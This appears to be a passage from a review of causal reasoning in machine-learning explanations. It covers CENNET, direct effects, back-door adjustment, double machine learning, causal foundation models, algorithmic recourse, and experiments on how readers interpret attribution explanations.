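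CENNET did clearly worse than LIME on HISTORY and SHUNT. For HISTORY, LIME always ranked the only direct cause first, while CENNET had the worst average rank of the five methods. For SHUNT, CENNET ranked the direct causes about four times as far down the list as LIME did. Isozaki and colleagues do not explain these results, so a user can't tell in advance whether a new dataset will resemble Hailfinder or HISTORY.

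The ten outcomes are also not fully independent. Both Hailfinder outcomes have the same single cause, and Antilock and Airbag share the same two causes. The researchers used one fixed random seed to train the networks and split the data. Their significance tests therefore compare test cases and don't show whether CENNET would still perform better with retrained networks.

Isozaki and colleagues argue that direct causes are easier to understand, lead more readily to useful action, and keep readers from forming false causal beliefs. The experiments had no human participants, and the ranks do not directly support any of these claims, because a correct list of causes may still confuse readers.

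### The neuron and the outcome can have different causes

Isozaki and colleagues write that CENNET eliminates pseudo-correlations, but they also say that those caused by hidden variables or by the selection of rows remain after the search.

Searching for the causes of neurons creates another problem, even when the table is complete. In the delivery company's data, a search for the causes of delivery time would drop the driver's allowance, because it gives no further information once distance and traffic are fixed. But if regularisation has led the network to rely on the allowance alone, distance and traffic give no further information about the neuron once the allowance is fixed. CENNET would then drop both real causes and keep the allowance, which is only pseudo-correlated with delivery time.

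This describes the network correctly but the deliveries incorrectly. Changing the target from the outcome to the neurons helped recover weak causes such as X₁, but it also removed the comparison that would have revealed the allowance.

The same happens with effects of the outcome. Suppose a neuron that raises the predicted salary is in its highest category for a third of all people, half of those with a degree, and 80% of those who rent a penthouse. If CENNET keeps both features, the degree has an explanation power of log 1.5 = 0.41 and the penthouse has log 2.4 = 0.88. The penthouse is a cause of the neuron, so no test on the neuron can reject it. In the CATECHOL experiment, the candidate columns included heart rate, an effect of the outcome. The published averages cover only the direct causes, so they do not show where heart rate ranked.

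The short lists that CENNET produces also conflict with the definition of a direct cause. In an ordinary trained network, nearly every input has some influence on every neuron, however small, so strictly speaking nearly all the inputs are direct causes. CENNET leaves many out only because its tests cannot detect their influence. With enough rows, it would keep more of them, including pseudo-correlated ones.

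The tests can go wrong in several other ways:

- **Categories that are too coarse.** Sun, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Sample-Efficient Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization*, warn that applying independence tests directly to categorised data can lead to incorrect conclusions. Suppose a neuron becomes active for customers over 40, and the age column has the categories under 30, 30 to 50, and over 50. Within the middle group, years of work experience help to predict who is over 40. Experience therefore stays connected to the neuron, although the neuron ignores it.
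- **Too few rows per group.** *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* notes that tests on categories lose power quickly as one holds more columns fixed. Five columns with three categories each divide 8,000 rows into 243 groups of about 33, so the PC algorithm may delete a real cause.
- **Columns that determine one another.** *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) shows that PC can fail when one variable is an exact function of another. If a table contains both age and an age band computed from it, and a neuron uses the band, each column makes the other redundant. PC deletes both lines, and age disappears from the explanation altogether.

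These tests may not be necessary for finding the causes of a neuron's activation. The network is a program, so an analyst can change one input, hold the others constant and see whether the activation changes. This experiment doesn't require categories or a significance level.

Causal discovery makes more sense when the features in the explanation are not the model's inputs. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, explain image classifiers using features such as the shapes in a picture, which one cannot overwrite directly like a cell in a table. In a simulation, vertical bars and circles determined the correct label, and circles also made rectangles more likely. When the researchers left circles out of the list of features, the FCI algorithm drew a two-headed arrow between rectangles and the network's output,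 correctly indicating a hidden common cause. Even so, their method finds causes of the prediction, as CENNET does. They suggest surveying users to find out whether such explanations help.

If the analyst already has a causal model of the inputs, an exact calculation can replace the search. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) presents an algorithm that finds every minimal set of inputs that is an actual cause of a prediction under a formal definition by Halpern and Pearl. The algorithm accounts for how the inputs influence one another, but it again explains only the prediction.

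### When an effect on the model is also an effect on the outcome

Cheng and colleagues test whether a yes/no feature is a direct cause of the outcome by switching it from 0 to 1 and averaging the change in the prediction over all rows. In each row, the change is

f(1, x′) − f(0, x′)

where f is the predicted probability of the outcome, the first entry is the feature, and x′ stands for all the other features. Many analysts already have the average, because it is the gap between two points on a partial dependence plot, a common chart of the average prediction as one input varies. According to *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023), such plots show natural direct effects, but on the model's output.

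For the effect on the outcome to be the same, two equalities must hold:

f(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x) = P(Y = 1 | do(X = x))

The first condition is that the model reproduces the true probabilities exactly. The second is that observing all the features gives the same probability as setting them, which rules out features that are effects of the outcome, hidden common causes of a feature and the outcome, and associations created by how the rows were selected.

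Under these conditions, f(1, x′) − f(0, x′) equals, in size as well as sign, the controlled direct effect of the feature on the outcome with the other features fixed at x′. Averaging this difference over rows gives the average controlled direct effect. The rows must also be realistic, because the data do not determine a true probability for, for example, a child with a driving licence.

Under the conditions above, a feature with a nonzero average is a direct cause. Cheng and colleagues also assume faithfulness and state that the average is then nonzero for direct causes and zero for all other features. But a direct cause can have an average of zero even if all their assumptions hold.

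Suppose half of all patients carry a gene. A drug raises their chance of recovery from 50% to 90%, but lowers it from 50% to 10% in everyone else. Doctors give the drug to 80% of carriers and 20% of other patients:

gene → drug → recovery ← gene

The drug raises the chance of recovery by 40 points for half the patients and lowers it by 40 points for the other half, so its average effect is zero. Yet the drug is a direct cause, and the data are faithful to the graph. Patients who took the drug recover in 74% of cases and the others in 50%, because doctors mostly gave it to patients it helps. An analyst should therefore look at the differences in individual rows before concluding from a zero average that a feature has no direct effect.

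Few tables contain every relevant variable, so Cheng and colleagues also consider hidden direct causes of the outcome. They accept two kinds of observed variable as substitutes for a hidden cause: its causes, which they call *activators*, and its effects, which they call *proxies*. Unlike an activator, a proxy may have no influence on the outcome. Cheryl's bananas, for example, are a proxy for her potassium deficiency. Accepting proxies may be reasonable when judging whether a model uses sensible information, but it could lead to bad advice, such as telling Cheryl to give up bananas.

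A proxy can also bring in other features. If a supermarket offer sometimes leads Cheryl to buy bananas, the graph is

offer → banana ← deficiency → migraine

On a day when she eats a banana, the offer is evidence against a deficiency, so an accurate model will predict a lower risk of migraine. Cheng and colleagues remove features that, like the offer, are not associated with the outcome on their own. This test misses another kind of false result, which arises when hidden variables connect a feature to the outcome through colliders that are themselves causes of the outcome. In random graphs with four hidden variables, the researchers found between 2 and 10 such cases per 100 graphs.

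They exclude hidden causes that have no cause or effect in the table, because these leave the model without part of the causal mechanism. This seems stricter than necessary. A hidden cause unrelated to all the features acts like random noise, so both equalities can still hold. In their simulations with 40 variables, increasing such causes from two to six lowered a logistic regression's accuracy from 79% to 65%, and the share of direct causes it identified from 83% to 70%. Noise makes weak effects harder to estimate from 10,000 rows, which could explain the decline without any bias.

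When no variables were hidden, the models identified more than 90% of the direct causes. This figure appears to be the share of true causes that had a nonzero average, in which case it does not penalise false positives. That is a serious omission, because a fitted model rarely gives an average of exactly zero, and the analyst has to decide how small an average to treat as zero.

Cheng and colleagues' test on the Insurance network shows that variables other than direct causes can rank highly when a model is accurate but not exact. The outcome was the cost of damage to the driver's own car, and its direct causes were the extent of the damage, the car's value and theft. A logistic regression and a random forest were both 98.6% accurate. For the logistic regression, the six largest averages all belonged to categories of damage or theft. For the random forest, categories of accident severity came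 fourth and fifth, and a category of the cost of damage to the other car came sixth, all ahead of theft. Neither of these variables is a direct cause in the network. Cheng and colleagues suggest that experts who know some of the direct causes could use such rankings to choose between equally accurate models. Without that knowledge, an analyst would have no reason to prefer the logistic regression's ranking to the random forest's.

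## When the user wants to act, estimating what a change would do

Even a correct list of direct causes does not show Tom how much his pay would rise if he changed one of them. Attributions do not give this number either, because they compare a case with the average case rather than with the same case after a change. In a linear model, a feature's marginal Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and the average. An employee with an average amount of training therefore gets zero for training, although another twenty hours might raise their pay by £1,000.

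To advise the user, the analyst needs to estimate how each feature the user might change affects the outcome. Each feature needs a separate estimate because it has its own mediators and its own common causes with the outcome.

### Choosing what to hold constant

Without an experiment, the analyst compares rows that differ in the feature but agree on certain other columns, called the *adjustment set*. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, give the standard formula, known as back-door adjustment. For a feature X and an adjustment set Z it is

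P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

where the sum runs over all values z. In the earlier example, A and Y are noisy copies of a coin toss Z. Setting A to 1 gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5, and so does setting A to 0, so the effect is zero.

The formula relies on several assumptions:

- **Ignorability.** Among rows with the same Z, nothing else connects the value of X with what the outcome would be under either setting.
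- **Positivity.** Every group of rows with the same Z includes every value of X. If sales staff never offer discounts to heavy users, the data cannot show what a discount would do for them.
- **No interference and no hidden versions.** One customer's discount does not affect another's renewal, and "discount" means the same thing for everyone.

Stith and colleagues note that ignorability is untestable in practice, so the argument for it must come from the causal graph. The analyst looks on the graph for *back-door paths*, which connect the feature to the outcome and begin with an arrow into the feature. Holding a column constant blocks a path that runs through it, unless the column is a collider on that path, in which case holding it constant opens the path. The aim is to block every back-door path without holding constant anything the feature affects.

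| Position of the column | Adjust for it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause of the feature and the outcome | Yes | It creates an association that is not an effect |
| Mediator | No, for the total effect | It carries part of the effect |
| Effect of both the feature and the outcome | No | It is a collider |
| Cause of the outcome only | Optional | It can make the estimate more precise |
| Cause of the feature only | No need | It makes the estimate less precise |

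*Paradoxical Collider Effect in the Analysis of Non-Communicable Disease Epidemiological Data* (2018) uses two simulated datasets of 1,000 rows to show how the choice of adjustment variables can change an estimated effect. In one, adjusting for a common cause removed the confounding and lowered the feature's coefficient from 0.471 to 0.289. In the other, which had no confounding, adjusting for a collider changed the coefficient from 0.326 to −0.416. The same problem arises in research on salt and blood pressure. Age affects both, so it belongs in the adjustment set, but the amount of protein in the urine does not, because salt and blood pressure both affect it.

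Dillon and colleagues suggest that adjusting for a column is generally safer when one is unsure about it, because a missing control can make an effect appear where none exists, while an unnecessary one tends to hide or split a real effect. This is reasonable for mediators but not for colliders, as the −0.416 shows. Leaving out every column that the feature could have influenced is a better default.

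Some earlier columns can also do harm. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a training course raises salary, and the table includes last year's performance rating:

course ← manager's enthusiasm → rating ← talent → salary

The rating is a collider, so this path is already blocked. Adjusting for the rating opens the path, and also adjusting for talent or the manager's enthusiasm would block it again. *On the definition of a confounder* (2013) uses this kind of structure to argue that a variable shouldn't be called a confounder just because adjusting for it changes the estimate. It proposes reserving the term for variables that precede the feature and belong to some minimal sufficient adjustment set, meaning a set that controls for confounding but would no longer do so if any member were removed.

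Such a set does not have to contain the common cause. If customers' need for a product influences their discount only through a salesperson's written estimate of their interest, adjusting for that estimate is enough, even if nobody has measured their need.

### Why one regression cannot give every effect

Medical papers often describe the patients in Table 1 and list the coefficients of a regression in Table 2. Readers may mistake each coefficient for the total effect of its variable, an error known as the *Table 2 fallacy*. *Generalised linear models for prognosis and intervention* (2019) explains that estimating the effect of a different variable generally requires a different model. In its example, researchers choose a model to estimate how starting chemotherapy affects the risk of blood clots. If the assumptions hold, the coefficient for chemotherapy has a causal meaning, but the other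 variables are included only to make that coefficient correct.

In the earlier example, a degree raises salary by £2,000 directly and by another £3,000 through a higher job grade. A regression on both columns gives a coefficient of £2,000 for the degree and £3,000 for the grade. The grade's coefficient is its total effect, because the regression holds constant the degree, which affects both grade and salary. The degree's coefficient is only its direct effect, so the analyst needs a second regression, without the grade, to estimate its total effect of £5,000. A regression on the grade alone would overstate the grade's effect, because people in higher grades more often have degrees.

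A SHAP plot has the same problem, because it explains one model with one set of columns. Shapley values average over many sets of known features, but the averaging doesn't account for which columns should be held constant for each feature according to the graph.

### Double machine learning

Common causes may act in complicated ways that a simple regression misses. *Double machine learning* lets flexible models deal with them. As Dillon and colleagues describe it, the analyst

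1. trains a model to predict the feature from the adjustment set, and subtracts the predictions from the actual values,
2. trains another model to predict the outcome from the same set, and again subtracts the predictions,
3. regresses what is left of the outcome on what is left of the feature.

The leftovers are called residuals. If r is the residual of the feature and s that of the outcome, the estimated effect is the slope

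Σ (r × s) / Σ r²

The reasoning is that, after accounting for usage and upgrades, the remaining variation in ad spend is as if by chance. If advertising works, customers who got more of it than predicted should renew more often than predicted.

The coin example is small enough to check by hand. When Z = 1, both models predict 0.8, so the residuals are 0.2 for a one and −0.8 for a zero. These are the 500 rows with Z = 1:

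| A | Y | Rows | Residual of A | Residual of Y | Rows × product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 320 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 12.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 80 | 0.2 | −0.8 | −12.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 80 | −0.8 | 0.2 | −12.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 20 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 12.8 |

The products add up to zero, and by symmetry so do those for the 500 rows with Z = 0, so the slope is 0/160 = 0. Without Z, both models could only predict the overall average of 0.5, and the slope would be 90/250 = 0.36, the raw difference. If Z completely determined A, positivity would fail, because every residual of A would be zero and the slope could not be calculated.

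The models in the first two steps should not predict the rows they learned from. A flexible model can memorise those rows, which leaves residuals that are too small. In *cross-fitting*, the analyst splits the table into parts and predicts each part with models trained on the others. *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?* (Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this in simulations with closely related estimators. With 200 rows, a model that predicted who got a treatment had an AUROC of at least 0.95 on the rows it was trained on but only about 0.71 on held-out rows. Cross-fitting increased the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true effect by 27.5 percentage points in a simple scenario and by 41.5 in a complex one.

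### Ad spend and discounts

In the simulated subscription business, advertising has no effect on renewal, but SHAP made it look effective. Dillon and colleagues used double machine learning to estimate the effect of ad spend, with the other seven columns as controls. These included usage and the time since the last upgrade, which affect both ad spend and renewal. The P-value was 0.85. If advertising had no effect, chance alone would produce an estimate at least this far from zero 85% of the time, so the data contain no evidence of an effect. On real data, an analyst should also report the confidence interval, because a high P-value can also come from having too few customers to detect a useful effect.

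The same procedure fails for discounts because the customer's need for the product, which affects both discounts and renewal, is not in the table. Double machine learning estimated a large negative effect, although the true effect is slightly positive. Data on more customers would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

This limits what adjustment can add to an explanation. *Glyph* (2026), a system that looks for patterns in clinical data, uses double machine learning to filter associations, keeping only those that remain positive and statistically significant after adjustment. The recorded confounders do not explain the associations that pass, but discounts would pass a similar filter for harmful factors.

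The company could learn what discounts do by assigning them at random. Where that is impossible, Dillon and colleagues suggest using partial randomness, such as an e-mail that nudges randomly chosen customers to try a feature, a policy that reaches some regions before others, or a strict revenue threshold for eligibility. Customers just above and just below the threshold should be similar in other respects.

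### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

*Sensitivity analysis* asks how much hidden confounding it would take to overturn a result. Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, give a formula for the case in which a hidden cause U shifts the outcome by the same amount whatever the value of the feature. Among rows that agree on the recorded columns,

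observed difference = true effect + γ × d

where γ is the effect of U on the outcome and d is how much more common U is among rows that have the feature. If Z is missing from the coin example, γ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and d is also 0.6. Their product is 0.36, the whole observed difference.

Suppose that, after adjustment, customers who got an onboarding call renew 10 percentage points more often than those who did not. A hidden trait that raises renewal by 40 points could explain the whole difference if it were 25 points more common among the customers who got a call, because 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10. The analyst can judge whether such a trait is plausible by comparing it with a recorded one. If heavy use raises renewal by 20 points and is 15 points more common among called customers, it accounts for only 3 points, so the hidden trait would have to account for more than three times as much. This comparison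 is reassuring only if the company recorded the most important traits. Several weaker hidden causes can also add up to the same bias.

Another check is to estimate an effect that must be zero. This year's call cannot have changed how much a customer used the product last year. If the estimate shows an effect when last year's usage is left out of the adjustment set, the customers who were called already differed from the others in some way the adjustment missed. Epidemiologists call an outcome like last year's usage a *negative control*. Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because a hidden cause may affect renewal but not past usage.

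### Pretrained models that estimate effects

An average effect can also be wrong for an individual. In the earlier drug example, the average was zero because the drug helped carriers of a gene as much as it harmed everyone else. Advice to one person should therefore use the *conditional average treatment effect*, the average effect among people with the same recorded traits.

Since 2025, researchers have released neural networks that estimate such effects for a new table within seconds or minutes, without further training. To train a network, its developers generate a huge number of artificial causal models. For each one, they simulate an ordinary table, then simulate the intervention and record the result. The network learns to predict that result from the ordinary table alone. The user then gives it a real table and specifies the treatment column.

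The user takes on the assumptions built into the training data. In *CausalPFN*, Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues (2025) trained their network only on simulated worlds in which the table contains every confounder. In *Do-PFN*, Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025) included worlds with hidden confounders, hoping that the network's estimates would show more uncertainty when the data do not determine the effect. They prove that training yields the best approximation on average over the simulated worlds, but stress that this does not mean the network can estimate every causal effect. *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) introduced a third network, CausalFM, with separate versions for different sets of assumptions.

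Stith and colleagues compared all three with older methods on data modelled on a study of job training. The participants' traits are real, but a fitted model generates the outcomes, so the true effect is known. The comparison groups come from two surveys, CPS and PSID. The table gives the error in the average effect as a fraction of the true effect, so a method that always estimated zero effect would score 1.

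| Method | Error, CPS | Error, PSID | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 0.17 | 0.24 | 18 seconds |
| Do-PFN | 0.88 | 0.89 | 2 minutes |
| CausalFM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 31 seconds |
| Double machine learning | 0.34 | 0.29 | 30 minutes |
| Separate models for treated and untreated people | 0.28 | 0.04 | 30 minutes |
| Weighting by the chance of treatment | 0.15 | 0.08 | not reported |

CausalPFN is fast and competitive, while the other two networks shrink their estimates of the effect almost to zero. Cresswell also helped develop CausalPFN, but Jung and colleagues, none of whom worked on either paper, likewise found it far more accurate than the other two on this kind of data. In both comparisons, the table is guaranteed to contain all the confounders.

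Tests on real experiments are rarer and narrower. Balazadeh and colleagues used five marketing trials in which companies had chosen at random who would receive an advertisement or offer. The true effect on each customer is unknown, so they ranked customers by estimated effect and checked whether the real effect was larger among those at the top. On a scale where the best method for each task scores 1, CausalPFN averaged 0.952 over six tasks, and the runner-up, the older X-Learner, averaged 0.944. CausalPFN came first in only one task, but by a wide margin. These scores come from samples of at most 64,000 rows. CausalPFN did worse on the full tables, some of which have around a million rows.

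Jung and colleagues took three trials, one of HIV drugs and two of bonuses for unemployed people who found work, and used outcomes measured before the treatment began, so the true effect is zero for everyone. CausalFM had the smallest error in one trial. In the other two, the smallest error came from a simple effect estimator that used TabPFN, a network pretrained only for prediction. However, any method that tends to estimate no effect will do well on this test, and CausalFM wrongly estimated no effect in the job-training data.

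Both sets of trials also have a limitation that matters more for explanations: the treatment was random, so there was no confounding to remove. Success in these tests therefore does not show that a network can handle a table like the one with the discounts. When Jung and colleagues hid a confounder in simulated data, the errors of most methods rose sharply. When they reversed the direction of the confounding without changing the true effect, CausalPFN's estimates changed when they should not have. Balazadeh and colleagues found that CausalPFN's uncertainty intervals were much too narrow for data unlike its training data, though a correction fitted to the observed outcomes fixed this in their tests.

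An alternative is to keep the explicit estimation steps and use a pretrained network only for the predictions inside them. Weckstein and colleagues tested this with TabPFN in simulations with complicated confounding. With 1,200 rows and cross-fitting, 93% of the method's 95% intervals contained the true effect, compared with 69% for the best conventional method and 5% for ordinary regression. Better prediction does not always lead to better effect estimates. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reports that improvements in prediction transferred to effect estimation, but according to *TabPFN-3* (2026), the next version did better on data from marketing trials and worse on a benchmark that includes the job-training data.

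An analyst still needs the causal graph to choose which columns to adjust for. Weckstein and colleagues supplied a sufficient adjustment set in every simulation and did not test tables with mediators or colliders. An analyst who gives a pretrained network every available column may therefore get a precise estimate of something other than the effect they want to know.

### Advice to a rejected applicant

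*Recourse* is advice to someone who has received an unfavourable decision, such as a rejected loan applicant. One real change can alter several inputs. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2021) therefore recommends the action that takes the least effort, whereas a counterfactual explanation would give the smallest change in the inputs.

In their example, a bank adds an applicant's salary to five times their savings and approves the loan if the total reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 has a total of $200,000. The counterfactual explanation holds savings constant, so it gives the necessary raise as $25,000. But if 30% of any extra salary goes into savings, a raise of $10,000 is enough, because it also adds $3,000 to savings and brings the total to 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000.

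This method still aims at the bank's decision. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2023), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse*, aim at the outcome. For an applicant with features x and an action a, the two requirements are

- causal recourse: model(x after do(a)) = accept
- improvement-focused recourse: P(Y = 1 | x, do(a)) ≥ a chosen target

Here "x after do(a)" means the features the applicant would have after acting, and Y = 1 means that they would repay.

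Suppose a bank accepts applicants whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 70%, and an applicant's predicted and actual chances are both 55%. Reliable payers tend to hold a certain credit card, so getting the card would raise the prediction to 75% but leave the actual chance at 55%. Paying off an expensive debt would raise both to 75% but take a year. Causal recourse recommends the card because it is easier to get. If 100 such applicants follow this advice, the bank lends to all of them and 45 default, instead of the 25 it expects. Once the bank notices and retrains its model, getting the card no longer helps later applicants qualify. Improvement-focused recourse with a target of 70% for the actual chance of repaying recommends paying off the debt.

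Applicants also want to know that the bank will accept them if they improve. König and colleagues show that a guarantee of improvement can provide this assurance if the predictions stay accurate after people act. For example, if applicants who follow the advice have a 90% chance of repaying on average, accurate predictions can be below 70% for at most a third of them, so a bank with a 70% threshold will accept at least two-thirds. A model that relies on the credit card would not stay accurate. A model that uses the outcome's direct causes is more likely to, because it relies on the same stability as invariant causal prediction.

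In their experiments, König and colleagues found that their method led to both improvement and acceptance when the causal knowledge was correct, while counterfactual explanations and causal recourse did not reliably achieve both. Predicting what an action would do for one applicant requires a full structural causal model, but a lender with only the causal graph and suitable data can still estimate how often the action helps similar applicants.

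## Wording the explanation and testing it on readers

By this point an analyst may have both attributions, which describe the model, and estimates of what changing some of the features would do, all for the same table. A feature can have a high attribution but no known effect. The writer has to decide whether to show readers such a feature before deciding how to describe it.

### Leaving a non-causal feature out or showing it

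In the simulated subscription business, the model predicts that customers who report more bugs will renew, although reporting a bug has no effect on renewal. A manager who never sees bug reports in an explanation is less likely to conclude that reporting bugs makes customers renew. Isozaki and colleagues favour such explanations, which include only direct causes, but did not test them on readers.

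Even a true statement about a non-causal feature can mislead people who have to act. Charles and Kendall (2025), in *Causal Narratives*, showed participants a small table with a choice (blue or green), an outcome (on or off) and a third column, Z. Participants decided how often to choose blue. They could earn a dollar if the outcome was on, minus a cost that grew as they moved away from an even split. The outcome was on in half of the blue rows and half of the green rows, so an even split was best. Z showed a special symbol only when the choice was blue and the outcome was on, which makes it a collider:

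choice → Z ← outcome

Some participants then read advice that pointed out two true facts. The symbol appeared only with blue, and whenever it appeared, the outcome was on. The advice was therefore to choose blue more often. Someone who takes these facts to mean that the choice affects Z and Z affects the outcome will reason that blue produces the symbol half the time, and that the outcome is on in all rows with the symbol and a third of the rows without it:

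P(on | blue) = ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅓ = ⅔

The same reasoning gives ⅓ for green, so blue seems to double the chance of success when in fact it changes nothing.

The main online sample had 1,527 participants. Those who read this advice chose blue more than half the time on average, though less than the 75% that would be best for someone who fully believed it. The recommendation itself may explain part of the shift, but people chose blue 7 percentage points more often on average than when the same advice accompanied a table in which its two facts were false. In another version, blue lowered the chance of success from ⅔ to ⅓, and many people who read the advice still chose blue more than half the time.

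The argument for showing the feature is that the model uses it. If the explanation omits bug reports, a customer manager cannot notice that the count on file is wrong, or foresee that the predictions may become less accurate when the company adds a button that makes reporting easier. Developers also lose a warning sign, since an explanation restricted to causes would have hidden the leaked column in the retailer's e-mail data.

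Leaving out correlates also means that the listed contributions don't add up to the full difference. Of the 45 points between Anna's prediction and the average, 35 come from her penthouse, so listing only her degree leaves most of the gap unexplained. A writer who wants a short list can combine the correlates in one line, such as "35 points come from information that reflects pay but is not believed to affect it".

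People can also form false beliefs when they are told nothing. Before they read any advice, only a quarter of Charles and Kendall's participants chose close to an even split. Other participants wrote advice for future ones. About half of it implied a causal link that did not exist, and some of this misleading advice led the people who received it astray.

None of these experiments compared the same explanation with and without its non-causal features, so the choice has to depend on the reader. An auditor or developer needs the full list of features. Someone who only wants to know what to do can manage with a shorter list if a fuller version is available on request. A third option is to retrain the model without the non-causal feature. This should reduce accuracy only slightly for ad spend, but more for a suppressor such as breakfast in the diabetes example.

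### Two statements instead of one

A compromise is to show everything in two separate statements, one on what the model used and one on what people believe affects the outcome and why. The manager can then see that bug reports raised the prediction but that nobody expects them to raise renewals.

Adding a correct statement to a misleading one may not be enough. Charles and Kendall showed some participants the misleading advice together with an accurate summary that set out how often each choice led to each outcome and recommended an even split. On average, their choices fell between the even split and the choices of people who had seen only the misleading advice, so they seemed to give some weight to both. When the researchers asked participants directly about two competing causal accounts, 92% assigned some probability to each. If the two statements look like rival opinions, readers may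 compromise between them, even though only one is about effects.

Placing the right information next to the wrong inference did not work well either in *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026). The three researchers, who had also worked on the earlier study of disease-risk explanations, interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a model that scores applications for a higher credit limit. Participants first interpreted an attribution chart, a counterfactual explanation, and a set of curves showing how one applicant's score changes as a single feature varies. All nine tried to judge a feature's importance from its curve, for example from its steepness, although the curves do not show importance. When they later saw all three explanations side by side, many kept relying on their favourite and took another chart as confirmation if it seemed to agree.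 A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable chart did not reliably correct them, because it never explained why the original inference was wrong.

Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that tells users when the current explanation cannot answer their question, gives the reason, and shows an explanation that can. The design follows research on teaching, which has found that people give up a misconception more readily when a text both explains why it is wrong and offers an alternative.

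They tested the chatbot on 316 people, each of whom saw either attribution charts or curves. One group saw only the explanation and a short note on what it showed. A second group could also question a restricted chatbot that explained why an inference was unsupported but offered nothing in its place. A third group could question the full chatbot. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without using the chatbot. The right answer to six of them was "cannot tell from this explanation".

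| Share of correct answers | Explanation only | Chatbot that states limits | Chatbot that also offers an alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution chart, questions it cannot answer | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Attribution chart, questions it can answer | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Curves, questions they cannot answer | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

The comparison with the first group is not entirely fair. Both chatbot groups saw an introductory page with instructions to find out what the explanation could and could not show, and with suggested questions similar to those in the test. They also spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the first group. The difference between the two chatbot groups is better evidence, since they had the same introduction and took about the same time. Readers also did better on the questions that the chart could answer, so they had not simply learned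 to click "cannot tell".

Stating limits without offering an alternative also had a drawback. People who used the restricted chatbot with an attribution chart rated the chart as less detailed than people without a chatbot did. This is a reason to follow "this does not show what would keep the customer" with whatever the company knows about keeping customers.

All the questions concerned the AI system's score. One asked what an applicant could change to get a score of 50, but none asked whether the change would make the applicant more likely to repay. The study therefore did not measure whether participants understood what causes repayment, and applying its results to the two-statement format is an extrapolation. The live chatbot also made mistakes of its own, choosing the appropriate tool for 83 of 100 sampled questions. For a report with a few predictable questions, text that a person has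 checked in advance may be safer.

### Rewording the retention explanations

The table applies these findings to invented customers of the subscription business. In the simulation, the company assigns sales calls at random, so it can estimate their effect directly.

| Type | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | This customer is likely to renew because of six bug reports (+8 points). | The model estimates a 72% chance of renewal. The six bug reports on file account for 8 points of the difference from the average customer. People who need the product tend to report more bugs and also tend to renew. We have no evidence that reporting more bugs would make this customer stay. |
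| Counterfactual | If this customer had reported five more bugs, they would have renewed. | If the file showed five more bug reports, the model would have predicted renewal. This describes the model's calculation. We do not expect more bug reports to change the customer's decision. |
| Advice | To keep this customer, reduce the discount and spend more on advertising. | Consider another sales call. The company assigned calls at random, and customers who got more of them renewed more often. We found no evidence that advertising affects renewal. We do not know what a larger or smaller discount would do, because sales staff offer bigger discounts to customers who already seem likely to leave. |

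In the first attribution, "because of" could refer to the prediction or the renewal. The new version specifies which number the bug reports changed and offers a non-causal reason for the pattern. Without such a reason, readers may come up with a causal explanation themselves, for example that customers who report bugs feel listened to.

The words "the model would have predicted" are not enough to keep readers from taking a counterfactual as a causal claim. Tešić and Hahn's participants saw equivalent words in every explanation and still became more willing to recommend a penthouse. The revised version describes a change to the customer's file rather than to the customer, then states separately what the company expects of the real customer. A writer who cannot honestly state an expectation should say that the effect is unknown.

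The original advice treats attributions as effects. If the company followed it, it would cut a discount that slightly helps and pay for advertising that does nothing. The revised version gives the evidence for the one action it recommends and separate reasons for not recommending the others. The data show no sign that advertising has an effect, and they are not enough to determine the effect of discounts. Writers often report both results as "no proven effect", but only the uncertainty about discounts is a reason to run an experiment before deciding.

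The earlier experiments on softer verbs suggest that replacing "causes" with "drives", "predicts" or "is linked to" would not achieve the same thing. The sentences in the table are untested, so a team that adopts them should check how its own readers understand them.

### Sentences to avoid and details to record

Sarpong and Commey list three claims from published applied papers that no standard attribution method supports without strong extra assumptions. Each fails for a different reason:

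- **A feature caused the prediction to be positive.** Anna's degree contributed 10 points to a prediction of 75%, but the prediction would have been 70% if the degree had been unknown. The degree did not put her above 50%. One has to run the model without the feature to find this out.
- **One more unit of the feature would change the prediction by the size of its attribution.** Suppose a linear model adds £50 of salary per hour of training, and an employee has 20 hours more than average. The attribution is £1,000, but one more hour would add only £50.
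- **One feature matters more than another for the real phenomenon.** The penthouse has a higher attribution than the degree, but only the degree affects pay.

A writer can check the first two claims, which are about the model, by changing its inputs. The third claim is about the world, and calculations on the model can't establish it without causal assumptions. Writers who give advice should add a fourth claim to the list, that changing a feature would change the outcome.

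In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey also proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that report additive attributions, such as SHAP and LIME. They illustrated it with a credit-risk model.

| Item | What to report | Credit-risk example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model and the exact output explained | Gradient-boosted trees, probability of default for one record |
| 2 | What counts as a feature, and any processing before display | 14 columns of the table |
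| 3 | The cases used for comparison | 1,000 rows from the training data |
| 4 | The value function, or how the method alters inputs | Marginal |
| 5 | How the method covers the sets of features | Exact TreeSHAP calculation |
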